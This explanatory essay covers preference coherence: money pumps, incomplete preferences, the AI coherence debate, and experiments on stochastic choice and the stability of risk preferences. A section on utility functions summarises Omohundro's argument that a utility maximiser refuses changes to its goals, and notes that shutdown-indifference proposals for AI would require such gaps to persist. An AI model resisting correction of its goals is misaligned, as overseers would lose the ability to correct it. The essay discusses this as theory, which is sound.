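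The same issue arises with records of purchases. The household that bought mostly coffee in January and mostly tea in June spent £9 each time, or £18 in total. If it had bought each basket in the other month, it would have spent £12. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) counts a record like this as containing a money pump. It also states the known result that a record contains no money pump if and only if one quasilinear utility function fits every purchase, meaning that the household always maximises U − cost, where U is the value in pounds it places on a basket. This household's purchases fit no increasing utility function, so they fit no quasilinear one either. But the £6 it could have saved is a loss only if its tastes were the same in both months.

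### Agents that keep what they have

An agent can also lack a utility function because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options. Gustafsson distinguishes this from indifference by whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the orange if it comes with a pound. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, and an extra pound for either option would not settle that choice.

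Some economists defend completeness by arguing that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) puts it. But Sartre's student will also do one thing or the other, and this doesn't show that he ranked them. Changing his mind every hour wouldn't settle whether he had ranked them either. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) presents short-term instability as an argument against completeness, then considers the reply that people have a complete ranking but report it with random fluctuations. It answers that people's preferences also change systematically with how the options are presented.

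Unranked options can also produce very stable behaviour. AI alignment researchers have discussed a model in which the agent is a committee of subagents, each of which can veto any trade. Suppose the committee has two members, who score the options as follows.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The committee accepts a trade only if at least one member's score rises and neither member's falls. If it has nothing, it will accept A or B, and from either it will move to having both. It won't swap A for B, because member 1 would veto the trade, or B for A, because member 2 would. If the members care about money, a dealer can't lead the committee through a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money, because every trade it accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before.

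Suppose two identical committees start with different options, one with A and the other with B. Every month for ten years, someone offers each committee a swap for the other's option, sometimes with a bonus that adds half a point to both members' scores. Both committees always refuse. No single utility function explains both committees' refusals, although they look like firm and opposite preferences. If u were such a function, the first committee's refusals would mean that u(A) ≥ u(B with the bonus) > u(B), while the second committee's refusals would mean that u(B) ≥ u(A with the bonus) > u(A).

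An observer could give each committee its own utility function, but she would then be treating a difference in starting options as a difference in taste. If she had swapped those options, each committee would have shown the other's apparent preference. The members' scores last for all ten years and explain why each committee repeatedly refuses to give up what it has, but only the committees' histories explain why one keeps A and the other keeps B.

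Markets can be path-dependent in a similar way. What the traders in a market collectively buy at given prices depends on how wealth is divided among them, which depends on their earlier trades.

People also tend to keep what they have, and economists disagree about why. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) observes that behavioural economists usually let preferences change with what a person owns, which treats one person with different possessions as several agents. Mandler objects that this makes many claims about preferences untestable and leaves no way to judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. Preferences that never change but are incomplete explain the same behaviour. On that account, keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

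Incomplete preferences can account for other patterns too. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou 2012) uses one model to explain status quo bias, putting off a choice, and the attraction effect. In the attraction effect, people choosing between A and B become more likely to choose A when the menu gains an option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B.

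The order of the options can matter as well. Mu's *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* models someone who works through a list, compares each candidate with her current favourite, and keeps the favourite if she can't rank the two. If she can't rank A and B, she chooses whichever comes first, like the canteen customer who always takes the first drink on the menu.

### Whether gaps cost anything

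Writers on AI often appeal to "coherence theorems", by which they mean proofs that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Critics reply that there are no such theorems. The usual candidate, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which the agent prefers) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed).

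It takes further assumptions to show that an agent that breaks the theorem's conditions would pay for what it could have kept for free, because the theorem itself does not concern losing money. Gustafsson tries to show this in his book. Completeness is especially important to his attempt, because his arguments for the other three conditions rely on it.

Gustafsson's simplest money pump for an agent with incomplete preferences has two steps. The agent has A, which it can't rank against B. A dealer offers to swap A for B, and then to swap B for A minus £1. If the agent can't rank B against A minus £1 either, it might accept both offers and end up £1 poorer. But it might also refuse the second offer and keep B. It could also refuse the first, since it has nothing better than A to gain and might lose £1. He therefore designs another pump that exploits this caution.

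| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A with £1 less | The dealer makes offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A with £2 less | The dealer makes offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B | The dealer makes offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets B with £1 less | It keeps A |

At offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse, since it can't rank A against B with £1 less. At offer 3 it therefore takes B, because refusing could leave it with B and £1 less and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. At offer 2 it might accept or refuse, since it can't rank A with £2 less against B. At offer 1 it pays £1 to avoid the risk of losing £2, although it could have kept A without paying anything.

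This reasoning depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up. Critics point out that an agent can instead follow the rule of never choosing an option it ranks below one it turned down earlier. If it refuses offer 1, it will then refuse offer 2. At offer 3 it might take B, but if it refuses B, it will also refuse B with £1 less. It is certain to end up with either A or B, so it has no reason to pay at the start. If the agent can foresee the offers and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule never requires it to act against a preference.

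Gustafsson objects that an option the agent has passed up is a sunk cost. He considers a similar policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and finds nothing irrational about departing. The critics can agree, because their agent avoids losses by following the rule, whether or not rationality requires it to. Gustafsson says he is defending an argument about rationality, not a practical way to extract money, and he isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. Predicting how an agent will behave depends on whether it can avoid the losses without completing its preferences, and the critics seem right that it can.

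There is also an older dispute about whether rationality requires completeness at all. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among those who argue that it doesn't, and Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, maintains that people can find their options incomparable without being irrational. Gustafsson answers that completeness requires only a procedure that would rank any two options if the agent compared them, just as a calculator has a procedure for working out sums rather than a stored answer to each one. If he is right, an agent may keep only this procedure between choices, and no stored ranking.

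The committee with vetoes avoids paying for nothing, but it can miss gains. Suppose it has A and someone offers it B in exchange. If it accepts, it can then swap B for A+, which is A with the half-point bonus for both members. Member 1 vetoes the first trade, so the committee never reaches A+, though both members prefer A+ to A.

Some researchers infer that the members would strike a deal. Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with A or B. With vetoes, it ends up with A half the time and B half the time. The members could instead agree always to swap A for B, and then to toss a coin to decide whether to swap B for A+. The committee would then end up with A+ half the time and B half the time, and both members' average scores would rise from 1.5 to 1.75. A committee that keeps this deal acts as if it preferred B to A and were indifferent between B and A+. A utility function can represent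 those preferences, so the deal completes the committee's preferences over the three options.

The critics reply that an agent that can look ahead doesn't need a deal. It can see that one plan leads to A+ and rule out keeping A, which it likes less. It then ends up with B or A+, and it doesn't prefer anything else it could have had to either of them. In other situations it can still lack a preference between A and B.

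Defenders of the deal answer that agents rarely know which offers are coming. But an agent that can't foresee its offers gains from fixing a preference only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose that half the time choosing B would lead to A+, and the other half choosing A would lead to B+ (B with a bonus). The agent misses a gain each time it makes the other choice. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses a gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If instead B leads to A+ 60 per cent of the time and A leads to B+ the other 40 per cent, always choosing B reduces the chance of a missed gain to 40 per cent.

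Formal work on incomplete preferences has produced a more general rule for agents that look ahead. An agent that follows it never takes a series of actions when another available series would predictably have made it better off by its own preferences. The gaps in its preferences need not close as it makes more choices, even though each refusal limits what it will accept later. Suppose someone ranks jobs within Leeds and within Lisbon by salary but can't rank a job in one city against a job in the other. However many offers she receives, she can only narrow them down to the best-paid job in each city, and her choice between those two remains arbitrary.

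Her past choices can still make her look more decided than she is. If she has turned down a job in Lisbon at €50,000 to work in Leeds, then under the critics' rule she will refuse the same job at €45,000 every time it comes up. An observer would see a repeated preference for Leeds, though she never ranked the Leeds job above the Lisbon job at either salary.

### Reasons to keep a utility function or acquire one

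The agent that paid £1 to keep the dealer away was protecting its Monday preference from its Tuesday one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, for the same kind of reason, an agent that maximises a utility function will usually try to preserve it. Suppose an agent gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 4, and will choose between them tomorrow. Tonight someone offers to alter its utility function so that it prefers B. Judged by its present function, the agent would lose 6 by accepting, because it would then choose B instead of A. It will refuse unless the offer includes something it currently values at more than 6.

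This gives some coherent agents a motive to make their preferences last, but coherent preferences don't necessarily last. To preserve its preferences, an agent has to foresee the change, be able to prevent it, and care about what happens afterwards. An agent that wants only to enjoy today has no reason to protect tomorrow's preferences, and neither does one that wants to get whatever it will prefer tomorrow.

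The argument also gives an agent less reason to preserve gaps in its preferences than to preserve its rankings. If an agent can't rank A and B, it has no clear reason to refuse a change that would make it prefer B, because it doesn't currently rank B below A. This is a problem for proposals to make AI systems safe to switch off by leaving them without a preference between shutdown and continued operation, since that gap would have to last.

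An agent whose preferences are incoherent to begin with may also stay that way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, sets out roughly what would have to be true for such an agent to make itself coherent:

- It can detect the incoherence, which may be hard if it has no clear access to its own preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority. Few people ever meet a dealer like the dean.
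- It treats the loss as a reason to change. The academic could conclude instead that the $60 was well spent, because it bought him three swaps that were each an improvement.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Someone with power over the agent, such as its designer, could also make the change. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

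Where the pressure does change an agent's preferences, AI Impacts expects the new ones to be close to the old. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on a value of exactly 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin.

AI Impacts also gives examples of waste caused by change over time. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other won't get far in either direction. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities will spend much of its effort introducing policies and then abandoning them. Each executive's preferences may be coherent, but we can call the result wasteful because the company has some interest that lasts through all three periods, such as profit. Likewise, the agent that traded on Monday and Tuesday wanted money on both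 days. If an agent has no lasting interest, it is hard to say what its changes of preference waste.

### Utility functions over whole histories

So far the options have been things like contracts, baskets and sums of money. An agent could instead have preferences over whole histories of events, and then any behaviour is coherent. AI Impacts attributes this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Whatever an agent does, it maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other history. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that series of twitches, and the academic who paid the dean $60 also maximises a function of this kind. Shah concludes that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, unless goal-directed behaviour is defined to include all behaviour.

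The objection also matters for whether preferences last. The agent that swapped B for A and back had no lasting utility function over what it would end up with, but it did have one over histories, which ranked having A on Monday, B on Tuesday and £2 less highest. Nobody can offer an agent the same whole history twice, so no retest could show whether its preferences over histories had lasted.

One reply is to limit how finely we may describe outcomes. Suppose the academic says that he prefers A with $20 less to B, but prefers B to "A with $20 less when I could have kept A for nothing". He could then refuse the dean's first offer and keep his cyclic preferences. Gustafsson answers that if every such distinction counted, no series of choices could be irrational. He would treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks it does here because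 the agent already knows that it won't keep A for nothing. He accepts that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, since someone has to judge what it is rational to care about.

Restricting the form of the utility function avoids some of that judgement. Suppose the utility of a history is the sum of a score for each day, less any money spent, and the same function scores every day by what the agent has. Then the trades on Monday and Tuesday can't both be part of the best plan. Paying £2 for one day with A makes sense only if a day with A scores higher than a day with B, and paying to return to B makes sense only if a day with A scores lower. The person with the coat could still defend her trades by adding the weather to the description of each day. But there will be other cold days, so an observer could check whether she takes the coat out on the next one.

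Others reply that we should expect simple utility functions. A function that lists every twitch is at least as long as a record of the twitches and doesn't help predict the next one, whereas "prefers tea to coffee" is short and predicts choices that nobody has observed. Evidence could therefore contradict the claim that capable agents act as if they had simple utility functions. Money pump arguments can't establish that claim, however, because an agent with a very complicated utility function can avoid money pumps too.

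## Telling preference from noise in repeated choices

If Ann's utility function ranks tea above coffee, she should take tea every time she can have either. But in experiments, people offered the same two options many times often switch between them. Suppose Ann takes tea on 15 of 20 Mondays. She may always prefer tea but sometimes choose coffee by mistake, she may prefer tea on most Mondays and coffee on the others, or she may like to vary what she drinks. To treat her 15 choices of tea as evidence of a lasting preference, we need a model of why choices vary, and the available models differ on what stays the same over time.

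### Models of variable choice

In the single-ranking noise model, each option has one fixed score, and random noise enters each time the agent compares two options. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced a version in 1927. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then

P(x over y) = Φ((u_x − u_y)/σ)

Here u_x and u_y are the scores, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of one σ gives 84 per cent. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 uses a slightly different curve, which makes the formula simpler:

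P(x over y) = v_x / (v_x + v_y)

where v is an option's strength, a fixed positive number. If Ann's strengths are 4 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for cocoa, she chooses tea over coffee 67 per cent of the time, coffee over cocoa 67 per cent, and tea over cocoa 80 per cent. Errors are most common when the options are close. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives the example of someone who lifts two gold coins once each, one of 100 grams and one of 105. She has about a 20 per cent chance of judging the lighter coin to be the heavier, so she may take the wrong one even if she always wants more gold.

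The random preference model, which the economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak studied in 1960, has no errors. On each occasion the agent draws a whole ranking from a probability distribution and chooses by it, so that

P(x over y) = the total probability of all the rankings that place x above y

Birnbaum's true-and-error model allows for both changing preferences and mistakes. Each agent has a true preference that lasts for a block of questions, and makes independent errors in reporting it. Suppose a share p of agents truly prefer A to B, and everyone has the same chance e, below one half, of choosing the wrong option. If each agent answers the same question twice within a block, then

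P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

The model also applies to one person over many blocks, where p is the share of blocks in which she prefers A. Unlike the random preference model, it allows true preferences to form a cycle.

The term "random utility" causes confusion because it is used for different models. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use it for models like Thurstone's, while Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, list it among the names for the random preference model. The two kinds of model overlap, because adding noise to every option's score produces a ranking for that moment. But in the single-ranking model Ann has a permanent ranking that noise partly hides, while in the random preference model only the distribution of her rankings has to last.

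The difference appears when she chooses from all three pairs of drinks in one afternoon. If the drinks have fixed strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and each comparison has fresh noise, her choices form a cycle on 18 per cent of afternoons, but they never do if she draws one ranking for the whole day.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose 80 per cent of people truly prefer A to B, and everyone errs 10 per cent of the time. On any one occasion, 74 per cent choose A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). It takes a second round of answers to distinguish this group from one in which every person chooses A with a probability of 74 per cent, independently each time.

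| | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preferences, 10% errors | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Independent draws, 74% for A | 55% | 7% | 38% |

In the first group, 18 per cent of people switched answers although nobody's preference changed. A researcher who knows only the switching rate can find the error rate by solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18, which gives e = 0.1, and can then work out p. The retest correlation in this group is about 0.53, even with fixed preferences. In the second group it is zero, because a person's first answer doesn't help predict her second.

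Real answers look much more like the first group's. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) asked 327 people to choose twice from each of ten pairs of gambles. These are the results for one pair, alongside the predictions of each model fitted to them.

| | Safer gamble both times | Riskier gamble both times | One of each |
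|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 181 | 75 | 71 |
| Independent draws | 143 | 37 | 146 |
| True-and-error (p = 0.72, e = 0.12) | 184 | 74 | 69 |

The other nine pairs gave the same result. Birnbaum's tests rejected independent draws for every pair but didn't reject the true-and-error model for any. This is evidence of lasting differences between people over the course of one experiment. It doesn't show that any one person's preferences stayed fixed throughout, and it provides no evidence about the following month.

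Errors also explain some choices that the random preference model can't. Birnbaum describes a choice between two 50-50 gambles, one paying $95 or $12 and the other $84 or $10. Anyone who wants more money ranks the first higher, so a model that draws only such rankings predicts that nobody will ever choose the second. If people switch on 18 per cent of repetitions, the true-and-error model implies an error rate of 10 per cent. It therefore predicts that people will choose the worse gamble about 10 per cent of the time, even if nobody prefers it.

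### Majorities that form a cycle

When a person's choices vary, we can't check directly whether her preferences are transitive, so researchers use conditions on how often she makes each choice. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if she chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires her to choose x over z at least as often as she makes either of the other two choices. The single-ranking noise model implies both if the noise is equally large in every comparison. Ann, for example, chooses tea over cocoa 80 per cent of the time, more than the 67 per cent for each of the other pairs.

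Under the random preference model, a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is coherent at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student who offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, an alumni centre (A), a library (B) and a coffee shop (C). She always chooses the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. By distance, her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. If each pair comes up equally often on each day, then over many weeks she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, although she always prefers the shorter walk.

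The random preference model does imply another condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. So if A is above B on 90 per cent of occasions and B is above C on 90 per cent, both hold on at least 80 per cent, and A must be above C at least that often. The adviser, who chooses A over B 2/3 of the time, B over C 2/3 and A over C 1/3, just passes this test, because the minimum for A over C is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A second adviser, who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C only 70 per cent, fails it, though she satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

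Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only the second adviser's rationality is in doubt. But someone with the fixed ranking ABC would produce exactly the same percentages as this adviser by erring 10 per cent of the time on the first two pairs and 30 per cent on the third. It would be odd to err most on the options furthest apart in the ranking, but that could happen if they were hard to compare.

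Passing the triangle inequality doesn't establish coherence either. Birnbaum imagines someone who chooses from all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she has the reverse cycle. Her total is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, so she passes, although her choices were incoherent in every round. Her overall percentages are almost the same as those of the adviser who wants a short walk. To tell them apart, we need to know which choices each person made in the same round.

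### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky describes trying to create cyclic choices deliberately, using five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each one after it added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances were close, but the better chance when the difference was large. Someone who follows this rule consistently will prefer each gamble to the next, and the last to the first.

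Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. One participant took the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the larger chance in 85 per cent of choices between the first gamble and the last. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's tests. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to a cycle, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

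The adviser's case shows that inconsistency alone can account for violations of weak stochastic transitivity, if inconsistency includes changes from one coherent ranking to another. Tversky held that it could not. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested his data against the random preference model. Six of his eight participants violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly in the statistical sense. They add that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's test in 1985 and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in his data was significant.

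Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set of cash gambles with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student violated the triangle inequalities significantly, and did so in both cash sets. The test was not too lenient to detect violations, since it caught 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated people whose choice probabilities violated the model.

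The result is evidence that preferences are coherent, but little evidence that they persist. Five gambles can be ranked in 120 ways, and under the model a person may draw a new ranking for every choice. The model therefore fits someone who kept one ranking throughout and someone who used dozens equally well. We also can't always work out from choice percentages which rankings a person used. If she chooses each of three options half the time against each of the others, she may be using all six possible rankings equally often or alternating between ABC and CBA.

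The statistical test also assumes that a person's 20 answers about one pair are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Birnbaum objected that the order of the answers is evidence against this. Across the 20 repetitions of Tversky's gambles, 15 of the 18 students gave answers that agreed less when the repetitions were further apart in time. He also cited an experiment he ran with Bahra, in which a few people followed one ranking perfectly through at least two blocks of questions and later followed the reverse ranking just as perfectly. Someone who drew a new ranking for every question would almost never do this. These people seem to have had rankings that lasted for a while and then changed.

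Birnbaum (2012) followed this with a formal test in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*. A computer shuffled the order of each student's answers about each pair 100,000 times. If the order carried no information, the real sequence should have looked like the shuffled ones. For eight of the 18 students, the real sequence differed significantly from the shuffled ones on at least one of two measures.

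Cha and colleagues, including Regenwetter, replied that these tests have unknown false-alarm rates. They also found that the results did not replicate in the same students' answers about the other two sets of gambles. A different test, which counts how often a student's choice from the same pair changes from one repetition to the next, gave significant results in about 3 per cent of 540 cases, no more than chance would produce.

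The failure to replicate within the same people is a serious problem for Birnbaum's claim. The 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because a count of switches can easily miss a gradual change. Suppose a student chooses one gamble 30 per cent of the time in her first ten answers and 70 per cent in her last ten. She will switch about 8.1 times on average, compared with about 9.5 for someone who chooses it half the time throughout. The standard error of the count is about 2.2, so the test would usually fail to detect the change in her preference.

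Both sides agree that there is little evidence for cycles in choices between gambles like Tversky's. Birnbaum reports that only an estimated 1 per cent of people in his study with Gutierrez had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles analysed. Of the 183 participants who answered most consistently, 77 per cent ranked the gambles the same way and another 9 per cent ranked them in the reverse order. For most of these participants, a single ranking plus errors describes their choices well.

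That conclusion may not extend to other gambles. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to Birnbaum, defends the view that specially constructed triples of lotteries cast doubt on all models with coherent preferences. To see how such a triple works, take three lotteries with equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £2, £4 or £9 |
| Y | £1, £6 or £8 |
| Z | £3, £5 or £7 |

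If each lottery is drawn separately, X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y pays more than Z in five, and Z pays more than X in five. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose in a cycle every time, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A researcher who allowed only coherent rankings would have to attribute at least one of these choices to error, however reliably the person repeated it.

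### People who switch on purpose

The models so far treat a switch as either a mistake or a change of preference. The economists John Hey and Chris Orme treated it as a mistake in their 1994 study of risky choices, and *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) describes this view as the classical one. But a person could also switch because she wants to, and a model that treats switches as mistakes would then count a deliberate choice as noise.

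Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between lotteries. In one part of the experiment, the same question came up several times, with other questions in between, and participants weren't told it would repeat. In another part, they were told they would answer the same question three times in a row. If people switch answers because their moods or circumstances change, switching should mostly disappear in the second part, since little can change between one answer and the next. Forgetting an earlier choice can't explain switching there either.

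In an earlier version of their paper, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) report that 90 per cent of participants gave different answers to the same choice between two lotteries when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent still did so when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the switching occurred where neither lottery was clearly better. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have the choice made by a simulated coin toss, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Most of those who switched between consecutive questions later said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

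Hedging makes some sense here because the experimenters paid for one question picked at random, so a participant who varied her answers got a mixture of the lotteries. If she chose lottery P twice and lottery Q once, and the experimenters picked one of those three questions, she had a two-thirds chance of playing P and a one-third chance of playing Q.

In one model, she might want a mixture because she is unsure how to weigh risks. Suppose P is worth £7 to her and Q £6 on one view of risk, and the reverse on another. If she is cautious and values each lottery by the less favourable view, both are worth £6. A coin toss between them could be worth about £6.50 on either view, so she prefers it to both. If she has this preference every week, she will keep switching between P and Q even though her underlying preference is stable.

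Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes random influences on preference stay the same while a person answers the same question three times in a row. If new influences can arise between consecutive answers, the random preference model can explain the switching too. They also consider the drift diffusion model, a form of the single-ranking noise model in which the agent gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Here they assume that she gathers no new evidence about a question she has just answered, so she should repeat her answer. The participants' payments for a coin toss and their explanations are harder to dismiss as noise, although people can invent reasons after the fact.

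Manghi and colleagues repeated the experiment with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. Each pair appeared four times among other questions, and then three times in a row. Switching rates fell from 34 to 20 per cent for easy pairs and from 38 to 27 per cent for hard ones. They attribute part of the fall to reduced inattention, and much of the remaining switching to deliberate choice.

This is hard to judge because their measure records whether a participant's answers to a question differed at all, and four answers give more opportunities to differ than three. Someone who errs on a constant 10 per cent of choices will give at least one different answer in 34 per cent of sets of four and 27 per cent of sets of three. A constant error rate could therefore produce much of the fall, and much of the switching that remained. Like Agranov and Ortoleva, they found almost no switching when one lottery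 was plainly better, which rules out simple carelessness but not errors that become more common when options are hard to compare.

The wider evidence is also mixed. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a later overview by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), reports that researchers have found a desire to randomise in choices about risk, time and other people's payoffs, and that this desire correlates across these domains. The correlation suggests that the desire is a feature of the person rather than of one set of questions. But Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed to separate the possible reasons for choosing a mixture, found that ordinary variability in choice explained most cases. A real preference for mixtures, or an inability to rank the options, explained only a small proportion.

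### Errors that look like a taste for risk

Noise can also make a preference look stable if people differ in how often they make errors and those errors lead to a particular score on the test. Of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's 327 participants, 183 changed at most one of their ten answers on the second round, and their estimated error rates were 4 per cent or less. For the other 144, the estimated rates were 9 to 32 per cent, depending on the question.

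*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) uses as its main example a test with ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble has the higher average payout in seven of the choices, so a person who cares only about average payouts chooses the safer one three times. Someone who answers at random chooses the safer one five times on average, and so appears to dislike risk even though her answers don't depend on the gambles.

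The same thing happens with price lists, a common way to measure risk preferences. In one list, each of 20 rows offers a choice between a sure payment and a 50 per cent chance of $300. The sure payment starts at $0 and rises by $10 a row to $190. A person who cares only about average payouts takes the gamble in the first 15 rows, is indifferent at $150, and then takes the sure payment. A person who answers at random takes the gamble in about ten rows, so she looks risk-averse. If the sure payments instead ran from $100 to $290, the first person would take the gamble in five rows before becoming indifferent, while the second would still take it in about ten and so look risk-seeking.

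Errors in choice could explain why some studies found that people with higher cognitive ability were less averse to risk, while others found the opposite. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 estimates from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion overall. The associations in individual studies depended on whether errors on the test looked like risk aversion or risk seeking. The researchers concluded that people with lower cognitive ability make more errors but don't have a different taste for risk.

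Retesting won't remove this problem if people's error rates stay the same. Suppose that everyone in a group cares only about average payouts, but half of them answer the ten-choice test carefully and the other half answer at random. The careful half choose the safer gamble three times on every test, while the others choose it five times on average, with a variance of 2.5. The variance between people's average scores is 1, and the noise adds 1.25 when averaged over the two halves. If they retake the test a year later and the same half answer at random, the retest correlation will be 1/(1 + 1.25), or 0.44. A researcher could easily mistake this for a moderately stable difference in risk aversion, although people differ only in how carefully they answer.

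She could detect the mistake by adding a second test in which the riskier gamble has the higher average payout in only three of the ten choices. The careful half would now choose the safer gamble seven times, and the others would still choose it five times on average. The people who looked more risk-averse on the first test would look less so on the second, and the correlation between the tests would be −0.44. If people differed in their taste for risk and answered equally carefully, the correlation would be positive.

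## Retesting the same people after weeks or years

Researchers have to retest the same people weeks or years later to find out whether a preference lasts beyond a single experiment. Most of this work concerns risk preference, which many long-running surveys include questions about.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni and colleagues pooled 33 longitudinal panels, split by country into 57 samples. The samples included 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. For each measure, the researchers correlated people's scores on every pair of occasions up to 20 years apart, separately by sex and ten-year age group. This gave them 74,264 retest correlations.

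### Noise and change in risk preference

Retest correlations over many different intervals can separate noise from real change. Noise lowers all of them in the same proportion, while change lowers the later ones more. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve with three parameters:

retest correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − s^t))

Reliability is what the correlation would be at t = 0. Change is the share of the reliable variance that comes from factors that can vary over time, and the rest of the reliable variance is permanent. Stability of change, s, is how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. If reliability is 0.6, change is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the retest correlation is 0.54 after one year, 0.40 after five and 0.30 after twenty. It levels off there because half of the reliable variance is permanent.

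Reliability in this sense includes anything about a person that repeats, including traits that aren't preferences, such as a tendency to answer carelessly. A mood that passes within a day counts as noise when the retests are months apart, even if it changed what the person preferred that day.

The panels contained three kinds of measure, and their reliability differed widely.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) | Least and most reliable domains |
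|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (propensity) | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | Work 0.52, recreation 0.66 |
| Reported frequency | How many times did you drink alcohol in the past week? | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | Ethics 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Behavioural task | How often does the person choose the riskier lottery? | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

The tasks had the lowest reliability, and the number of items can't explain this. In general, measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. Most of the tasks combine several choices, while most of the ratings and frequency reports are single questions.

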